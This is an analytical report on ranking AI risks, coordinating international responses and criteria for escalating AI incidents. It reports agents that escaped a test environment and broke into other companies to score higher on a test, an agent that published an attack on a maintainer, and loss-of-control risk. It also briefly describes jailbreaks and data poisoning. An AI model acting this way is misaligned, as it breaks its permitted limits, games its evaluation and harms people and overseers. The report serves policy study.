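Other shifts show why such rankings should be read with care. Six years after covid-19 began, pandemics and biological risks lost more perceived importance than any other risk, though pathogens have not become any less dangerous. The UN warns that a lower rank for an environmental risk may mean only that the danger is less visible, and that less visible problems often lose funding. It also says that its rankings "measure perceptions of risk", a line quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN survey shows rising fears of major war* (2026).

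### AI over two years and over ten

The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,300 experts for its *Global Risks Report 2026*, and "adverse outcomes of AI" ranked 8th for 2026, 30th over the next two years and 5th over the next ten.

AI ranked higher among the risks for 2026 than among those for the next two years, where it was close to the bottom, because the two rankings come from different questions. For 2026, respondents each named one top risk, and the 4% who chose AI, roughly 50 people, were enough to put it in 8th place. For the longer periods, respondents scored the severity of every risk. A very worried minority can raise a risk's rank when people name only one, without doing much to its average severity score.

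The World Economic Forum suggests that AI's two-year rank may be low because respondents think the harm is still fairly distant, or because they see AI as part of other risks. If they see it as part of other risks, the rank would understate their concern about AI, because AI contributes to both misinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years, and cyber insecurity, which ranked 6th.

Even if the harm is distant, its rank doesn't show when to start work on it. A water company can change a password in an afternoon, but major trade and climate agreements have taken years to negotiate. For a risk that needs a treaty, the ten-year list is the better guide to what governments should be discussing now. UN survey respondents in 2024 seem to have expected harm from AI in the medium term, as 42% thought it would do significant harm to a large part of humanity within one to seven years, a higher share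 than for any other risk in that period.

The World Economic Forum also asked which approaches had the greatest potential to reduce the most severe risks. Its options separate global treaties from agreements among a small group of countries, such as the Wassenaar arrangement on arms exports. The UN's "multi-government action" covers both, although six governments that control most of the chip supply chain could reach a deal far more easily than all 193 UN member states could.

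### A thousand Americans and one company

Neither survey polled the general public. In June 2023, the Collective Intelligence Project, an American non-profit, tried to ask the public directly by running a public ranking, with OpenAI as what it called a "committed audience". OpenAI agreed to attend a discussion, consider the results and reply to them, but did not agree to follow them.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) reports a survey of 1,000 people recruited to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. Participants chose between two endings at a time to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure as AI is made safe, and could also write their own. Each of the final 136 endings, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants, got a score based on how often participants chose it.

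The five highest-scoring statements all came from participants. In the top statement, a participant wanted people to understand fully what AI systems are and how they work, and worried about relying too much on something they don't understand. A call for sufficient regulation came second, and a proposal to scrap regulations and let the technology "run wild" came last. When the organisers sorted the statements into 15 categories, oversight, understanding and governance ranked highest. Misuse was the highest-ranked category of harm.

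Six participants then met with OpenAI. One, who said they used ChatGPT every day, feared losing the ability to think independently, much as people who rely on GPS stop memorising routes. In its written reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance needed more thorough evaluation and a clearer explanation, but it did not name a new test or set a deadline. The rest of the reply mostly listed work already under way, including grants for experiments in public input and a network of outside testers.

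The method let people raise concerns that the organisers had not thought of, which a fixed list of 24 or 28 risks does not allow. But the organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one saying that humanity should not be "dabbling in AI AT ALL", so people who wanted AI development to stop could not vote for that. The winning statement also combines two ideas, so some people may have voted for better public understanding without being especially afraid of overreliance. None of the statements included a trade-off, which makes it easy to prefer more oversight.

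The exercise took place when AI mostly meant a chatbot in a browser window. One of its recommendations was to tell users that chatbots would not remember what they had said the day before, which many chatbots now do. Participants also had little reason to think about agents that carry out long tasks on their own, so their order of priorities should not be read as what Americans want in 2026.

### Whose order should count

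Experts are better placed than the public to answer questions of fact. Most people cannot judge whether thieves could run a stolen model without its safeguards, or what might go wrong when thousands of AI agents interact. Experts can also notice a danger before it reaches the news, though news coverage can influence them too. Risk experts and academics made up 39% of respondents to the UN's survey in 2024.

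But ranking different kinds of harm also requires deciding how much each matters, and technical knowledge doesn't settle that. Suppose experts agree completely on the yearly damage from two risks (the figures are invented):

| | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 20 | $100 million |
| Risk B | 5 | $400 million |

If preventing a death is worth $10 million, harm A costs the equivalent of $300 million and harm B $450 million, so B comes first. At $30 million per death, A costs $700 million and B $550 million, so A comes first. The two are equal at $20 million. Better forecasts would not help to choose between these values. The same problem arises when the harms are lost privacy or weaker democracy, for which there is no obvious exchange rate.

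The best argument for asking the public is that users and affected people have little say in what developers build, even though the 272 experts thought they were the most exposed to nearly every risk. Members of the public may also know things specialists don't. One participant in the 2023 process was visually impaired and relied heavily on AI, and so had reason to care about the harm that restricting it could do as well as the danger of leaving it unrestricted.

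Public rankings are poor at comparing risks that few people have heard of, and their results can depend on how the questions are worded. They also depend on who takes part. A thousand Americans can't represent everyone who uses an American company's chatbot. Even the UN's survey drew 46% of its answers from Europe and North America, and about 15% from two Asian regions where more than half of humanity lives.

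It would make more sense to divide the work between experts and the public than to choose one group. Experts could estimate the likelihood and effects of each risk, and a representative group of citizens, after hearing what the precautions would cost, could decide how to weigh deaths against money, privacy or political freedom. This would spare citizens from guessing at the chance of a cyberattack and keep experts from accidentally settling a moral question when they fill in a severity scale.

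Governments' own priorities also matter because governments have to sign and enforce any agreement between them. The UN defends its survey partly by arguing that perceptions determine which policies win support, and this is true even of mistaken perceptions. A country that ranks AI far below debt and food shortages is unlikely to send its best negotiators to a conference on AI, however good the experts' estimates are. A survey of governments could help predict this, but only 83 of the UN's 1,111 respondents in 2024 were officials of member states.

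## Forms of coordinated response and the harms they fit

Respondents to the UN's survey favoured action by several governments, which could range from a monthly phone call between two agencies to a treaty with inspectors. Joint action on AI currently takes four main forms: developers warn each other about dangers, national institutes test models together, legislators impose the same minimum duties on every company, and companies or governments agree to limit how fast or how far AI advances. These forms require very different amounts of trust and suit different problems.

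### Sharing warnings

A jailbreak is a way of wording a request that gets around a model's safeguards. If it works on one company's chatbot, it may also work on a competitor's. The company that discovers the jailbreak can fix its own model, but the competitor may not know about it until someone warns them.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading AI companies set up in 2023, runs a channel for such warnings. In March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) names six members: Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They share three kinds of information:

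- **Flaws**, such as jailbreaks or ways to corrupt a model's training data.
- **Threats**, such as who is trying to break into a developer's systems and how.
- **Capabilities of concern**, such as signs that a model could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, for example to design tests or repair their own systems.

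Information sharing suits best-shot problems, where one party's discovery can protect everyone. It requires little trust, because a company that receives a jailbreak can test it on its own model the same afternoon. It helps less with weakest-link problems such as model theft, because a careless developer can learn from a warning that thieves are using a new method and still not spend money on better security.

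One obstacle is competition law, which restricts what rivals may agree on or tell each other because such contacts can hide a deal to raise prices or hold back products. Sharing a list of jailbreaks is unlikely to worry a competition authority, but discussing what future models will be able to do might. The companies' lawyers helped define what the agreement covers, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

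Secrecy is another obstacle. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if they fear fines, lawsuits or the loss of a commercial advantage. It therefore recommends that sharing information not trigger a legal duty to report an incident. This makes sense for flaws that companies catch in testing. But reporting laws would bind the Forum's own members, so legislators should be careful not to extend the protection to events that hurt people.

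It is hard to tell how well the channel works. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* says that exchanges of jailbreak collections and safety protocols have supported members' efforts to make their models safer, but it gives no figures for warnings sent or flaws repaired. The full agreement is not public either, as a commenter points out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders can't check whether a member that stays silent faces any penalty. The commenter thinks private channels could still be valuable, because a company's lawyers may let it show other developers sensitive research that they would not let it publish.

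The channel's six members do not include xAI or any Chinese developer, although the Forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies. It is still exploring how to share with governments. Until it starts sharing with them, a national agency that wants to warn water utilities about a new AI-assisted attack will have to rely on a developer choosing to tell it.

### Testing together

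Governments don't have to rely only on what companies tell them. Several have set up institutes that test AI models, and in November 2024 these formed a network. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network, originally the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has since changed its name and now concentrates on the science of testing. Its members compare methods, run the same tests and discuss why their results differ. They have carried out at least three joint exercises:

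| Exercise | What the institutes tested |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | One model, using two different software platforms for running tests |
| February 2025 | How to test models in different languages |
| Published July 2025 | AI agents, for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity |

The pilot's published findings concern testing methods more than the model's safety. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes used the pilot to examine how differences in method affected the results and how to make testing tools work together. Such differences matter because two competent institutes can easily reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose an AI agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a test server on each independent attempt. An institute that allows one attempt will probably report that the agent failed, while one that allows ten will probably report that it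 succeeded, because the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Two governments need to agree on how many attempts a model gets at a test before they can agree on which models are too dangerous to release. Joint testing solves this interoperability problem. It can also help in an assurance game, where each developer will take precautions if it is confident that its rivals will too, because a test that everyone accepts can provide that confidence.

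The third exercise covered best practice for testing agents. The Australian Department of Industry's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that Britain, Singapore and Japan led it. UK AISI also lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya and South Korea as participants. The list does not include the United States or China, which produce most of the world's notable models. The network later met in Seoul and produced a best-practice document, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

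Joint testing fails if nobody acts on the results. The network can agree that a model is dangerous, but it has no power of its own to stop a company from releasing it. Tests also go out of date, so agreement on how to test last year's agents is useful but doesn't show that this year's are safe. In November 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports.

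### Turning a category into a legal duty

The European Union (EU) has gone further by requiring companies to assess certain risks. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm. As adopted in 2024, the Act presumes a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet these duties. It names four systemic risks that every developer following its safety chapter must assess:

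- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**: the model helps someone to make or use such weapons.
- **Loss of control**: people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence**: the model makes serious cyberattacks easier to carry out.
- **Harmful manipulation**: the model helps to change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale, for example through deception.

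Developers also have to look for other systemic risks that their own model might pose.

Cyberattacks appear in the MIT repository too, in subdomain 4.2, but that entry doesn't oblige anyone to do anything. Under the Act and the code, the same category leads to a series of tasks:

1. The developer tells the European Commission that it is building one of the most advanced models.
2. It decides in advance how much cyber risk it will accept, and how it will recognise a model that exceeds that level.
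3. It tests the model, for instance by checking whether it can break into a practice network, and estimates the risk.
4. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards or holds the model back.
5. It sends a report on the tests and safeguards to the Commission's AI Office, which can question the results.

Addressing this category of risk has become a duty because there is now a responsible company, a deadline, a document that officials can read and a penalty for not complying. The developer still chooses much of the detail, including how much risk to accept, so two companies could comply while accepting different levels of risk.

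Signing the code is voluntary. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find another way to show that it does.

The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. During that year, according to the Commission, its AI Office received information from developers and held technical discussions about their practices. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, require a company to reduce a risk, and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

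For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.2 billion. Whether this changes the company's behaviour depends on the chance that it gets caught. Suppose skipping a proper assessment would let it release a model early and earn an extra €100 million. If the chance of receiving the maximum fine is 5%, the expected fine is €60 million, so the company still gains by skipping the assessment. At 10%, the expected fine rises to €120 million, which is more than the extra earnings. The AI Office's ability to spot a poor assessment therefore matters as much as the size of the fine.

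Common duties suit weakest-link problems because they can raise the standard of the least careful company. For example, the code requires signatories to protect their models from theft, which a voluntary warning channel can't do. Common duties also weaken the incentive to move to a country with looser rules, because they apply to any company that offers its model in Europe, wherever it is based. But a company can avoid the duties by keeping its model out of Europe, and theft from a developer with no European business would be just as dangerous.

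A list can also narrow attention, because companies will probably spend more on the four risks the code names than on those they have to identify themselves. The four are reasonable choices, and two of them, weapons and cyberattacks, ranked near the top in the survey of 272 experts. Power centralisation also ranked near the top, but it isn't one of the four.

In the United States, six companies have accepted similar duties without a law requiring them to. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent committee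 of the board. Trump called the accord morally binding but said AI companies should police themselves.

The outside auditor could be valuable, and legislators could later turn the written promises into law. But the accord has no fine to change the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, so it is unlikely to stop a company that can gain customers by being careless.

### Limits on pace and capability

The most demanding form of joint action is an agreement to hold back AI development. Interest in such an agreement grew on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the incident had forced the company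 to pause its model training and that developers might have to "pace the rate of AI development".

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance ..." needed to pace automated AI development (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). The signatories want the tools to exist in case a slowdown becomes necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026), which is a more modest request than an immediate slowdown.

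Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has since proposed actual limits. In September Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, cooperation between democratic governments and industry to govern the pace of development, and coordination with China on safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned these ideas into an outline for legislation with five parts. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentary on the essay, describes them in more detail:

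- **Risk assessments** would cover every frontier model from the start of its training or internal use, since thieves can steal a model before its release.
- **Testing and auditing** would be the job of government agencies or licensed outsiders. The government could block a release or even a training run.
- **Embedded evaluators** would work inside each company with access like an employee's, much as supervisors work inside large banks.
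- **A speed limit** would make a company wait before it used a new model to develop the next one. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, give the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.
- **Capability thresholds** would stop a company from going beyond a certain level of capability until its safeguards were good enough.

The speed limit is meant to slow a cycle in which each model helps to build a better one. Suppose each cycle takes 120 days, which allows about three new models a year. A 75-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 195 days and allow fewer than two. Anthropic already uses a 14-day wait, which would allow about 2.7 in this example. It has also delayed the start of its next model's training by six weeks.

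Amodei opposes a general pause and gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and companies can build it safely. The proposed power to block a training run could still stop a particular company for a long time.

On the day Amodei published the outline, OpenAI's Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Companies would raise these limits only after proving their safeguards. Parekh points out that their essay proposes no waiting period, no enforcement and no role for government. Such limits seem unlikely to hold in a race, because a company that secretly ignored them could gain a lead while its rivals waited.

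### Why limits need verification

A company that receives a warning from another can check it and benefit from it at once. Suppose the sender loses 0.1 points by sending a warning and the recipient gains 1. If the recipient never sends anything back, the sender can stop after losing 0.1. The warnings a company sends are useful even if it hides some of what it knows.

A company that agrees to a limit promises not to do something, but its rivals can't see inside its data centres to check. In the prisoner's dilemma between two developers, a fine of 1.5 points outweighed the 1 point gained by carelessness because it was certain to be imposed. If inspectors catch only some violations, the expected fine is 1.5 multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so that chance must be above two thirds. Raising the fine to 5 would lower this threshold to one fifth, but no fine is large enough without inspection.

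Late detection may not be enough either. If a developer secretly uses a new model to speed up its research, it may be far ahead by the time anyone finds out. A rival that fears this has a reason to break the agreement first, even if it would prefer that both kept it.

The kind of limit affects how hard it is to check. In September Amodei suggested either a limit on the computing power that companies use for research into new capabilities or thresholds for the capabilities themselves. Amodei now prefers thresholds because they reward a company for making its models safer. That is a good reason, but thresholds are probably harder to verify. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre and measure the electricity it uses, but finding out what a model can do requires access to the model, skilled testers and some assurance that the company hasn't hidden its best version.

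Embedded evaluators could provide that access in the United States and check whether a company had obeyed the waiting period, which outsiders could otherwise hardly tell. An agreement with China would need inspectors whom both governments trusted, or technical checks that showed enough about compliance without revealing how to build the model. The lack of such tools is a good argument for the employees' letter, because governments that start developing them during a crisis will probably be too late.

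### The Manchester Compact

Britain hopes to reach an international agreement when it takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

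- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check whether developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves good purposes, such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

None of these guardrails sets a maximum speed or level of capability. As outlined, the Compact would mostly combine information sharing, independent testing and common standards. The principle of human control could lead to a limit on AI that improves itself without human direction, but negotiators would still have to decide how much human involvement is enough, because one engineer approving every decision made by 10,000 agents would technically count.

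Britain's AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries, which could help governments that don't have their own testers.

The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover the developers of most leading models, but getting both countries to accept strict terms would be difficult. In September 2026 the G20's members backed an American position that favours existing regulators over new AI watchdogs, though TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026) reports major differences on oversight and safety. The Compact would still be possible, because existing regulators could carry out inspections. But a text that all members can sign may have few binding duties, like the Paris Agreement. It might be more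 effective to combine a general statement from the whole G20 with a stricter agreement among the few countries that host the largest data centres.

### Does coordination serve the leading firms?

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Sacks argues that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of risk assessments and audits, but that the plan would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses now use.

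The argument about costs is sound but incomplete. If compliance costs $50 million a year, it takes 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion and half the revenue of one that earns $100 million. The smaller company might close or sell itself to the larger one.

Sacks worries about too much regulation, whereas Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticizes the proposal over who would write the rules. Karpf supports regulation and agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive called for a slower pace. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, likewise wants regulation without leaving its design to Anthropic and OpenAI.

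A framework that OpenAI published in 2026 gives some support to the second worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the framework is far more specific about preemption, which would stop US states from making their own rules, than about how to measure risks, where to set thresholds or who would assess the models. If preemption were enacted first, companies would be free of state AI laws before the system meant to replace them existed.

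Amodei's outline differs in that federal law would mainly set a minimum, states could go further in most areas, and a company that obeyed the rules could still face lawsuits. These would be odd choices for a company that only wanted protection from regulation, although large firms would still have an advantage from fixed costs.

One reply to Sacks is that small models can be dangerous too. VandeHei and Allen report that AI safety advocates have long worried about models that people can download and customise, because some of these would have few guardrails. Another possible reply is that rules for frontier models could exempt small ones. Both replies are hard to use for the same model, because somebody has to pay for the audit if the model is dangerous enough to need one, and there is no reason to audit it otherwise. A capability threshold could separate the two cases, and a public fund could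 pay for audits of dangerous models whose developers can't afford them.

The effect on competition would also depend on which developers have to wait. Rivals can catch up if only the developer with the most capable model has to stop at a threshold, but the leader is more likely to keep its place if every developer has to wait the same number of days after each new model. Legislators could check who would have to wait under a company's version of the rule before accepting it.

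A rule that benefits a company isn't necessarily bad. Airlines, for example, benefit when safety standards make people willing to fly. The better reply to the charge of regulatory capture is to keep companies out of decisions about the thresholds and penalties that affect them. This also helps with competition law, because an agreement among rivals to hold back their products could look like a cartel, whereas a law requiring all of them to do so is a public decision that voters can reverse.

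### Which response fits which problem

| Problem | Form of response | What it needs to work |
|---|---|---|
| One actor can stop the harm, as with a biased hiring tool | No joint action | A responsible actor with enough power |
| Best shot: one discovery can protect everyone, as with a new jailbreak | Information sharing | A safe channel and someone able to use the warning |
| Assurance: each will be careful if it expects others to be | Joint testing with published results | Methods and testers that all sides trust |
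| Weakest link: one careless company can endanger everyone, as with stolen model weights | Minimum duties in law | Coverage of every relevant company, and penalties |
| Prisoner's dilemma: each gains by racing ahead whatever the others do | Limits on pace or capability | Verification, and penalties larger than the gain from cheating |
| Concentration of economic power | None of the four fits well | Competition authorities willing to act against large companies |

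Some harms need more than one form of response. A limit on capability is useless without tests that measure capability, and a law against careless security works better if companies hear about new methods of attack. Governments can start with the easier forms, such as sharing warnings and comparing tests, while they work on the harder ones. Neither of these requires an international treaty, and both can begin with a few willing participants.

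These arrangements are poorly suited to addressing concentration of economic power because most of them leave the leading companies' position unchallenged. Information sharing leads those companies to work more closely together, and tests measure what models can do, not who owns them or who receives the profits. Minimum duties can raise smaller competitors' costs. A limit on the pace of development might slow the concentration if it gave rivals time to catch up, but it could also protect the companies already in front.

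International talks have not filled this gap. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) found that G20 documents on AI cover subjects such as worker protection and access to education but leave ownership, the distribution of profits and market power largely unexamined. The Manchester Compact's four guardrails don't mention these last three subjects either.

Competition authorities already have some of the necessary powers, such as blocking mergers and stopping a dominant company from shutting out its rivals. They could also share evidence and divide the cost of large cases. But these powers mostly deal with how a company treats its competitors. If a company came to dominate much of the economy simply because its AI was better and cheaper, it might not have broken any competition law. Governments would then have to consider taxes, public ownership or other ways of sharing the gains.

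## When an AI incident should be passed to other countries

Governments can draw up rankings, registers and agreements in advance, but when an incident happens, someone still has to decide whether to tell other countries, and which ones. Suppose an official learns that thieves may have copied the weights of a powerful model. The rank of model theft in the national risk register doesn't help the official decide whether to alert a counterpart in Tokyo before anyone has confirmed the theft.

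Waiting for confirmation can be expensive. In a hypothetical example, if a false alarm costs $2 million in wasted work abroad and an early warning of a real theft prevents $400 million in damage, the official should send the warning whenever the chance of a real theft is above about 0.5%. The threshold should be higher if false alarms make other governments slower to react next time, so governments have good reason to agree beforehand on which incidents warrant a warning.

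### What developers have to report, and how fast

Existing laws mostly cover an earlier step, in which a developer reports an incident to a regulator. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the European and Californian rules as they stood in April 2026 and found no working criteria for deciding when one country should pass an incident to others.

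| Rules | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Serious incidents, such as a death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | Two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious and irreversible disruption; longer for most others |
| EU code of practice, for the most advanced general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of weights |
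| California's SB 53 | Four kinds of critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents at large developers | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred |

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

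A short deadline is useful only if the event counts as an incident. Under SB 53, the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury. A developer may know within a day that its weights have been stolen, but it can't see what the thieves do with them. If they use the model three months later to attack a hospital abroad, the developer may never connect the two events. The EU code handles this better because its signatories should report a theft within five days, even if no one has been hurt.

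Near misses can take much longer to reach a regulator. Under the EU code, developers may mention them in the updates they send every four weeks on an unresolved serious incident, or in a final report up to 60 days after the incident ends. Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires developers to report near misses separately, though Britain is considering ways to collect them.

### Where the eight criteria came from

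To fill the gap between countries, Gomez and colleagues looked at how emergencies are handled in other fields, including public health, banking, cybersecurity, nuclear power and aviation. The most developed model is the International Health Regulations, the rules under which countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization. National officials answer four questions: whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are "yes", the country must report the event within 24 hours, even if officials haven't confirmed the cause. Countries must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new type of human influenza, regardless of the four questions.

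The team started with 27 possible criteria for AI. It kept those that mattered to the decision, had a precedent in another framework, and were practical to judge with the little information available early in an incident. It dropped intent because officials rarely know it early on, and because a deliberate disease outbreak needs the same warning as a natural one. It also dropped the affected industry because a severe incident deserves the same response in a bank as in a hospital. The team merged several other criteria, such as the speed of spread and the number of countries affected, into one.

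### The flowchart

The eight remaining criteria form a sequence with three possible outcomes. Officials may **escalate** an incident, which starts an international response; send an **alert**, which gives other countries information or offers help; or **discard** the incident, which leaves any response to the country or company concerned.

| Step | Question | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did AI help to cause the incident? | No: discard. Yes, even if the evidence is weak: continue |
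| 2 | Is the AI system in scope? | The framework excludes no fields, so continue |
| 3 | Has any of three emergencies occurred (listed below)? | Yes: escalate at once |
| 4 | Does the incident share a cause with another recent one? | Yes: judge their combined harm. No: judge it alone |
| 5a | Has harm occurred in a recognised category, such as physical harm, privacy or financial loss? | Yes: go to 5b. No: go to 6 |
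| 5b | Has harm in any one category reached level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? | Yes: escalate. No: continue |
| 6 | Do other countries need to help contain the incident or respond to its spread? | Escalate, alert or continue, depending on the spread |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country have consequences in others? | Yes: escalate. No: continue |
| 8 | Was this a near miss that could have reached level 4 or 5, caused by a flaw that others may share? | Yes: alert. No: discard |

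The emergencies in step 3 are:

- An AI system has given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Someone has taken the weights of a model that could greatly help with misuse, and nobody has confirmed that the theft is contained.
- A developer cannot confirm that it is able to correct or shut down a system.

In each case, the time to intervene is short, the harm could be irreversible, and nobody can see both the danger and its effects.

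Step 4 groups incidents if they involve the same technical component within about 30 days, the same kind of use or users within 60, or the same behaviour in different models within 90. The time limits are longer for patterns that take more time to notice.

In step 6, confirmed harm in two or more countries is enough for officials to escalate an incident. If harm has been confirmed in only one country but is still spreading across borders, they escalate when containing it requires action abroad or when it is irreversible. Otherwise they send an alert. They can also alert other countries when the affected country lacks the capacity to respond.

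Step 5b uses the MIT severity scale. In the version the 272 experts used, one to 99 casualties is level 3, so an AI accident that killed 60 people in one town would not be escalated on severity alone. An accident that killed 200 would be, even if the local authorities had already switched the system off and other countries could do nothing useful. This is hard to reconcile with the principle, which Gomez and colleagues state elsewhere, that a severe incident one country can handle is a domestic matter. Escalating on severity alone is defensible in the first few hours, when it may not be clear whether the danger has been contained. After that, officials should be able to end the international response without waiting for the damage to be repaired.

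### One near miss, step by step

In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz took less than three minutes to get into an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform where AI agents have accounts. They obtained about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens, which work like keys to accounts. An attacker could have used the tokens to impersonate agents, some of which had permission to handle money. Gomez and colleagues took the case through every step:

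1. AI's role was doubtful, since leaving a database open is an ordinary security mistake. Doubt alone doesn't end the process, so the case continued.
2. The platform was in scope.
3. None of the three emergencies had occurred.
4. The team knew of no recent incident with the same cause.
5. The exposure affected privacy and finances, but the harm reached only level 2 or 3 because Moltbook closed the hole within hours.
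6. The harm was not spreading.
7. No permanent damage had consequences abroad.
8. Criminals could have caused level 4 or 5 harm with the tokens, and other agent platforms might have the same weakness. The result was an **alert**.

Step 6 is open to argument. The 35,000 addresses probably belonged to people in several countries, and a strict reader could count the loss of privacy as harm in each country, which would mean escalation. The result also depended on information that only Moltbook had. Its access logs might show that criminals had found the database before Wiz did. If those criminals had used the tokens to move money, the same flaw would have led to escalation at step 5b.

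### Ten incidents and their outcomes

The team tested the framework on ten reported incidents, including Moltbook. For most of them, the team also created variants by changing details such as the number of countries affected.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-linked hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate | Severity |
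| Users made sexualised images of real people with xAI's Grok | Escalate | Harm in many countries |
| Moltbook exposed its database | Alert | Near miss |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Irreversible harm across borders |
| An AI agent published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert | Could be severe if repeated widely |
| Indian police stopped an alleged plot to use ricin, a poison | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
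| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets in Gaza | Discard | Military use |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting in Canada | Discard | AI might have revealed the danger but did not cause it |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-made news and videos | Escalate | Combined severity |
| A Russian network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate | Combined severity |

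The framework worked best on the espionage case, a distinct event with a clear victim and a documented role for AI. The ricin plot was harder because the main suspect was a doctor who already knew some toxicology, and any record of help from a chatbot would be with the police or the AI company. In a hypothetical variant where AI had helped make the poison, the case escalated immediately at step 3. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a case like the original plot may need a "hold for investigation" status, which seems better than discarding a possible chemical attack because the evidence is not public.

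That variant was also the only clear test of step 3, which is meant for the most urgent dangers, because none of the ten original incidents met the step's conditions. Step 3 therefore has less evidence behind it than the other steps.

The team discarded the military incident because it was military, which contradicts Step 2, where no fields are excluded. The incident would have been the most severe of the ten. The team proposes referring such cases to another body or at least recording them. The people who designed the criteria also decided how to apply them, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different answers. Exercises with officials who had no part in the design would test the criteria more rigorously.

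### Harms that the rules can miss

Every trigger depends on definitions of what counts as an incident and how bad it is, and on data that somebody can check against those definitions. In their summary of *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado recommend mapping who can see what at each stage of an incident. They also recommend adopting imperfect working definitions now and improving them with use.

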